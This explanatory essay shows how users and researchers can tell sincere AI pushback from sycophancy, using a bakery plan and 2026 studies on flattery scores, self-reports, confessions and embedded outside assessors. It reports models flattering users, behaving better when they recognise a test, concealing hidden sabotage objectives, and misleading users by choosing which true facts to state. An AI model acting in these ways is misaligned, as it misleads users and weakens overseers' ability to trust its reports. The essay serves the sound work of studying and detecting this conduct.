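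Agreement is much better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems separately and took the most common answer. On one mathematics competition, this method chose the right answer from a pool of candidates 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for a majority vote among repeated attempts by one model. The models' wrong answers tended to differ, so a wrong answer was rarely the most common. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the problems from two competitions, but did so on 3 per cent of graduate science questions and 14 per cent of a broad multiple-choice test. The question of whether a bakery will fail has only two answers, so two assistants that both get it wrong will always agree.

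An owner can avoid this problem by asking each assistant for faults instead of a verdict. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent, because the two models noticed partly different errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

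With two lists of faults, the owner can check each item, starting with the oven, instead of counting votes. Agreement between the lists matters little, and an invented fault wastes only the time it takes to look it up. But even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten of the planted errors, and the owner has nothing to check when neither assistant mentions a fault.

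## How can sincere pushback be told from the other kinds?

An owner who has no faults to check can still test the assistant with two experiments that follow from the definition of sincere pushback. The owner first changes something that doesn't affect whether the bakery will survive, such as who wrote the plan. A sincere answer should stay the same. Then the owner changes something that does matter, such as the rent, and a sincere answer should change.

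Both steps are necessary because an AI that gives everyone the same warning passes the first, and an AI that agrees with whatever it is told can pass the second.

### Tests a user can run

Each version of the plan needs a new chat, because the AI would otherwise see the earlier versions. Asking the same question every time helps, for example "What is the chance, as a percentage, that this bakery will close within two years?" A percentage shows small shifts that a verdict in words can hide.

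The owner should also repeat each version several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the AI warns about the plan in 8 of 10 chats that present it as a stranger's and in 5 of 10 that present it as the owner's. The gap may reflect flattery, but chance alone would produce one at least that large in that direction about one time in six.

The easiest thing to change is whose plan it is. The owner can present the same bakery plan as a stranger's, as a competitor's and as their own, and the AI's risk estimate should stay the same. A lower estimate for the owner's plan than for the stranger's points to sycophancy, and so does a higher one for the competitor's, because most people would like to hear that a competitor will fail. The competitor version may also bring out faults that the AI left out of its friendlier replies, and the owner can check those whatever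 the AI's reasons for mentioning them.

Next, the owner can say in one chat that they expect the bakery to succeed and in a separate chat that they expect it to fail, without giving reasons in either. If the AI puts the risk at 30 per cent in the first chat and 60 per cent in the second, the owner's mood accounts for the difference. If the figures are reversed, the AI is probably objecting for the sake of it.

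The owner can also argue back. "I don't agree" contains no information about the bakery, so the figure should hardly change. "The landlord has agreed to halve the rent" does, so the figure should change. An AI that drops its warning after the first remark is sycophantic, and one that keeps the same figure after both is stubborn. The owner can try bad news too, since an AI that responds readily to a lower rent but barely to a higher one is still flattering the owner.

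Finally, the owner can submit a sound plan and a flawed one that differ in one important way. For example, both plans could forecast sales of 300 loaves a day, with an oven that can bake 400 a day in one plan and only 180 in the other. An AI that gives both the same warning is probably giving a stock response. Separate chats are better here too, because seeing the plans side by side could help the AI find a fault that it would have missed in the flawed plan alone.

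| What produces the reply | Own plan or a competitor's | Hopeful owner or gloomy owner | Bare objection, then good evidence | Sound plan or flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | Same figure | Same figure | Holds, then moves | Warns mainly about the flawed one |
| Sycophancy | Kinder to the owner's | Sides with the owner | Gives way at once | Depends on what the owner seems to want |
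| Scripted caution | Same warning | Same warning | Repeats the warning | Warns about both |
| Performed disagreement | Harsher on the owner's | Opposes the owner | Finds a new objection | Objects to whichever the owner likes |
| Stubbornness | Same figure | Same figure | Holds both times | May tell them apart at first |

The last column distinguishes a stubborn AI from one following a script. The stubborn AI may have judged the plan carefully before it stopped listening, so its first answer can still be informative.

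Few assistants will fit neatly into one row. In the published tests, some models held firm on some topics and gave in easily on others, so an owner who has tested an assistant on questions about bakeries has learned little about whether it will hold firm on medical questions.

### Forty plans

These tests show what changes the AI's answer, but not how often its warnings are right. To measure that, the owner needs plans of known quality. Suppose an accountant judges 40 bakery plans sound, then adds one serious fault to each of 20 chosen at random. The owner submits all 40, each in a separate chat. The AI warns about 16 of the flawed plans and 6 of the sound ones.

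The AI therefore warns against 80 per cent of flawed plans and 30 per cent of sound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.7. If a fifth of all plans are flawed, a warning raises the probability that a plan is flawed from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 7 per cent.

The test gives good evidence that the warnings depend on the plans. If the AI had scattered its 22 warnings at random, at least 16 would have landed on flawed plans only about once in 550 tries. But it gives only a rough idea of how much a warning is worth. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

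√(1/16 − 1/20 + 1/6 − 1/20) ≈ 0.36,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 5.4. At the lower end, a warning raises the risk from 20 per cent to only 25, which is hardly worth acting on. At the upper end it raises the risk to 57 per cent. With 200 plans of each kind and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 2.1 and 3.3, but no owner is going to submit 400 plans. A bank or a consumer organisation might.

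The accountant's judgement also affects the result. If two of the six "false alarms" were about serious faults that the accountant had missed, the AI would have warned about 18 of 22 flawed plans and 4 of 18 sound ones, and the ratio would be 3.7. The owner should therefore read the AI's reasons in those six cases before counting the warnings against it.

The planted faults may differ from the ones that close real bakeries. An AI can be good at noticing that an oven is too small but poor at judging whether a street has enough customers. The ratio of 2.7 measures how well the AI detects the faults the accountant planted, and it applies to forecasts only to the extent that those faults resemble real ones.

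### A formal version of arguing both sides

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the comparison between the hopeful and the gloomy owner into a score. They took 500 prompts from each of three collections: posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, pairs of answers to compare, and contested yes-or-no questions. To each prompt they added a sentence leaning one way, such as "It is certainly the case", or its opposite, "It is certainly not the case". The facts in the prompt stayed the same, and the model had to reply with a single choice. The score is

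*S* = log₁₀[(*P*₊ + *τ*) / (*P*₋ + *τ*)].

*P*₊ is how often the model gives a particular answer, such as yes, when the user leans towards it, and *P*₋ is how often it gives that answer when the user leans away. The constant *τ* is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A model that answers yes to 60 per cent of the questions when the user leans towards yes, and to 30 per cent when the user leans away, scores log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means the user's leaning made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved away from the user's view.

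All six models had positive scores on the Reddit posts. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, meaning it blamed the poster roughly three times as often when the user did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times. The models were generally easier to sway when choosing the better of two answers, and in one condition Mistral scored 5.97. It must have chosen the first answer about 93 per cent of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user didn't. That is extreme behaviour, but the score is so high largely because of the constant *τ*. If *τ* had been one thousandth, the same choices would have scored about 3, so averages that include such cases should be read with caution.

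Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35 on contested questions when the user sounded certain. It said yes less than half as often when users were certain the answer was yes as when they were certain it was no. Performed disagreement would produce this pattern, but a one-word answer isn't enough to establish the cause.

The form of the user's remark also mattered, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" swayed the models most consistently. When Llama 4 Scout compared answers, confident commands produced a score of 1.83, while questions produced a score close to zero. An owner is more likely to get an independent opinion by asking whether the plan will work than by saying that it will.

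Bhalla and Gligorić also tried telling the models not to be sycophantic. This helped some of them a little, but made Llama agree more and pushed Claude Haiku into disagreeing. A longer procedure worked better. Before giving a final answer, the model had to work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption. This brought most scores close to zero, though it pushed Claude Haiku further into disagreement.

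A model that ignores the user would also score near zero, so Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet real evidence for or against the claims while it followed the procedure. Its answers still changed in response to the evidence. They ran this check on only one of the six models.

### When a change of mind is justified

The sentences that Bhalla and Gligorić added contain almost no evidence, but a baker's opinion of a bakery might contain some. In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues try to separate sycophancy from a justified response to an opinion by asking the model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. In the first, nobody has expressed an opinion. In the second, a named third person believes that the outcome will occur, and in the third, the user does. The shift between the first and second conditions shows how much weight the model gives to an opinion. Any further shift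 between the second and third occurs only because the opinion is the user's, so they count it as sycophancy.

The shifts are in log-odds. The tests used mostly small or older models and covered three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a particular culture. The last row of the table shows one model after extra training.

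| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | 0.66 | 0.12 |

A further shift of 0.08 would turn an estimate of 50 per cent into 52, and one of 1.16 would turn it into 76. GPT-4o mini's estimates moved a good deal in total, but most of that movement was a response to hearing an opinion, whoever held it. Comparing only the first and third conditions would have made all of it look like sycophancy.

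The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third person. This is reasonable for the three tasks, but an owner may know things about the bakery that a stranger doesn't, and the owner's view would then deserve some extra weight.

A second measure checks whether a change of mind is the right size. Suppose an AI gives a bakery a 50 per cent chance of success. Asked about contracts to supply a local café, it says that 60 per cent of successful bakeries have one and 20 per cent of failed ones do. By Bayes' rule, news of such a contract should raise its estimate to

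(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 per cent.

If the estimate rises only to 60, the AI is giving too little weight to evidence that it considers strong. Suppose the owner then adds "I believe it will succeed", and the estimate rises to 75. That is the figure the AI's own assumptions imply, but the AI reached it by deferring to the owner, which offset its underreaction to the evidence. Atwell and colleagues found that when a model had reacted too little to the evidence, sycophancy usually brought its estimate closer to the Bayesian figure, and when it had reacted too much, sycophancy moved the estimate further away.

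This measure doesn't require anyone to know the truth, so it could apply to a bakery that hasn't opened. But it checks only whether the model's figures are consistent with one another, and they often aren't. Even when nobody had expressed an opinion, the models' estimates differed from their own Bayesian figures by about 30 percentage points (root mean square). An owner who did this calculation could easily mistake ordinary inconsistency for flattery.

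A model can mostly stop giving the user's opinion more weight than other people's and still be swayed by it, so measuring only that difference can mislead. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on its own most consistent estimates, and the extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from almost nothing to 0.66, so in total the model still moved about two-thirds as far towards the user's opinion as before.

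### What these tests can miss

An assistant that remembers its user can spoil the comparison between the owner's plan and a stranger's, because it may recognise the plan. Switching memory off solves this, but the owner is then testing an assistant they don't normally use. Calacci and colleagues found that a stored profile can increase agreement considerably. The owner can ask the same question with memory on and off. The gap between the figures shows the profile's effect, some of which may be legitimate if the profile includes relevant facts about the business.

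Even without memory, models make assumptions about the person they are answering. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI. The copy trained on documents saying that users mostly want to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other copies. It was also the least sycophantic when giving advice, so it would do best on a test for flattery. But its firmness seems to have come from an assumption that users have bad motives, which is no reason to believe what it says about a user's plan.

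Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this as one of three reasons why tests of a finished model are insufficient. Forty tidy business plans, half of them with one glaring fault, look a lot like a test. A model that recognises this might search for faults more carefully than it would for an owner who only wants encouragement. Plans as untidy as real ones, and questions in the owner's usual style, make the model less likely to recognise the test.

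Developers can train a model to pass any published test, deliberately or not. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that models trained to score well on their measure might learn to hedge or always disagree. Tests built from an owner's private plans are less vulnerable to this. A test that includes good evidence as well as empty objections is also harder to pass by responding the same way every time.

None of these tests would reliably expose an AI that states only true facts but chooses the ones that will please the user. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, this kind of AI misled even users who had been forewarned. Presenting the plan as a competitor's may reveal some of what such an AI leaves out.

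### Comparing statements with what is inside the model

Researchers who have a model's parameters can look directly for its estimate of whether a claim is true. Pandey's study of attention heads found that models can carry a signal that a claim is false while agreeing with it. Kumar and colleagues used a related method to check whether their retrained copies' statements about users were sincere. They gave the original model simple true and false statements about cities and translations, and found a pattern of internal activity that separated the two. They then measured the same pattern in each copy as it processed claims about why people use AI.

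Each copy's internal activity represented the account it had learned as truer than the competing accounts, and the copy said the same when asked. The copies were sincere by this standard, but their accounts contradicted one another about what most users want, so at most one could be right.

Like Pandey's signal, this pattern may be less clear for a forecast about a bakery. Users of a commercial assistant also can't see its internal activity, so they would depend on the developer or someone the developer gives access.

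### Asking the model about itself

Simply asking an AI whether it is flattering the user is unlikely to reveal much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted what they did. For direct questions, the average correlation was close to zero (0.04), and the models almost always denied being sycophantic. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models instead chose which of two situations would be more likely to produce a given behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general did nearly as well, at 0.16, so the little that the models got right may not have come from knowledge of themselves in particular.

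Training can make models more likely to admit their faults. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models also became more likely to confess to hidden objectives that the researchers had given them for tests of sabotage, even when instructed to conceal them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a confession after its main answer. The confession is rewarded separately for its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. *Split Personality Training* itself goes further and trains a small set of extra parameters to produce the honest report. These stay switched off while the main model answers, so training them can't change how the main model behaves.

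A confession is informative only if innocent models rarely make one. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned three ordinary models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of the traits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. Suppose a model with the trait would confess 80 per cent of the time. It would then be about 4 times as likely to confess as an innocent model with Llama's rate of false confession, and at least 32 times as likely as one with the Qwen models' rate.

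Specific detail doesn't make a confession more reliable. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden trait confessed to specific, alarming goals that mostly reflected the wording of the question. Among the 14 models with a hidden trait, the confession rate varied greatly with the trait and the question.

Retraining a model can also change how honest it is about its mistakes. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small open model that had learned to report its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times, changing only the random seed. Across these runs, the trained models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures.

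Tiny differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in its later answers. The ten versions admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most were much narrower.

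The cause seems to be that the reward didn't specify when to admit a failure. Feng and colleagues found the same drift in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", when nothing in the training determined when the model should use it. When they trained the model to use the phrase after one marker and omit it after another, 19 of 20 runs ended with perfect compliance. A developer who wants reliable admissions probably has to train for them explicitly. Penalising models for drifting from their earlier behaviour on failed puzzles also made admissions more consistent, but the smaller models then solved fewer puzzles.

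These were mostly small models with one kind of reward, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, also varied in how many puzzles it solved. Still, two versions of an assistant could score equally well on every ability test but differ widely in how often they admit they couldn't work something out.

### Outside assessors

Users can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity or training records, but in the autumn of 2026 two developers began to let some outsiders do so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR staff now work in its offices. Anthropic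 can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's work is the closest to the question of sincerity. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models, and that they will see the models' unedited reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models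 try to undermine their developer's control and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts.

Unlike the running model, an assessor has a reputation that a false report could ruin. Admitting an assessor can also signal that a developer's models are honest, since a company whose models deceive people has more to lose from an honest report. The strength of that signal depends on the terms. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one reason to be lenient. But OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for further access, can ask for redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both organizations also expect a larger assessment in 2027, which could give Transluce a reason to avoid a quarrel.

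Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, not whether its models are honest, but it illustrates the problem. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

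This is less damaging because the assessors have the right to describe what they couldn't see or publish. METR listed the important evidence it had to leave out, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. If an assessor reported that the bakery's accounts existed, the broker selling it could no longer claim to have none. The buyer would then have good reason to expect bad news, unless the broker had another reason to keep the accounts private. A developer can nearly always give such a reason by saying that it needs to protect trade secrets.
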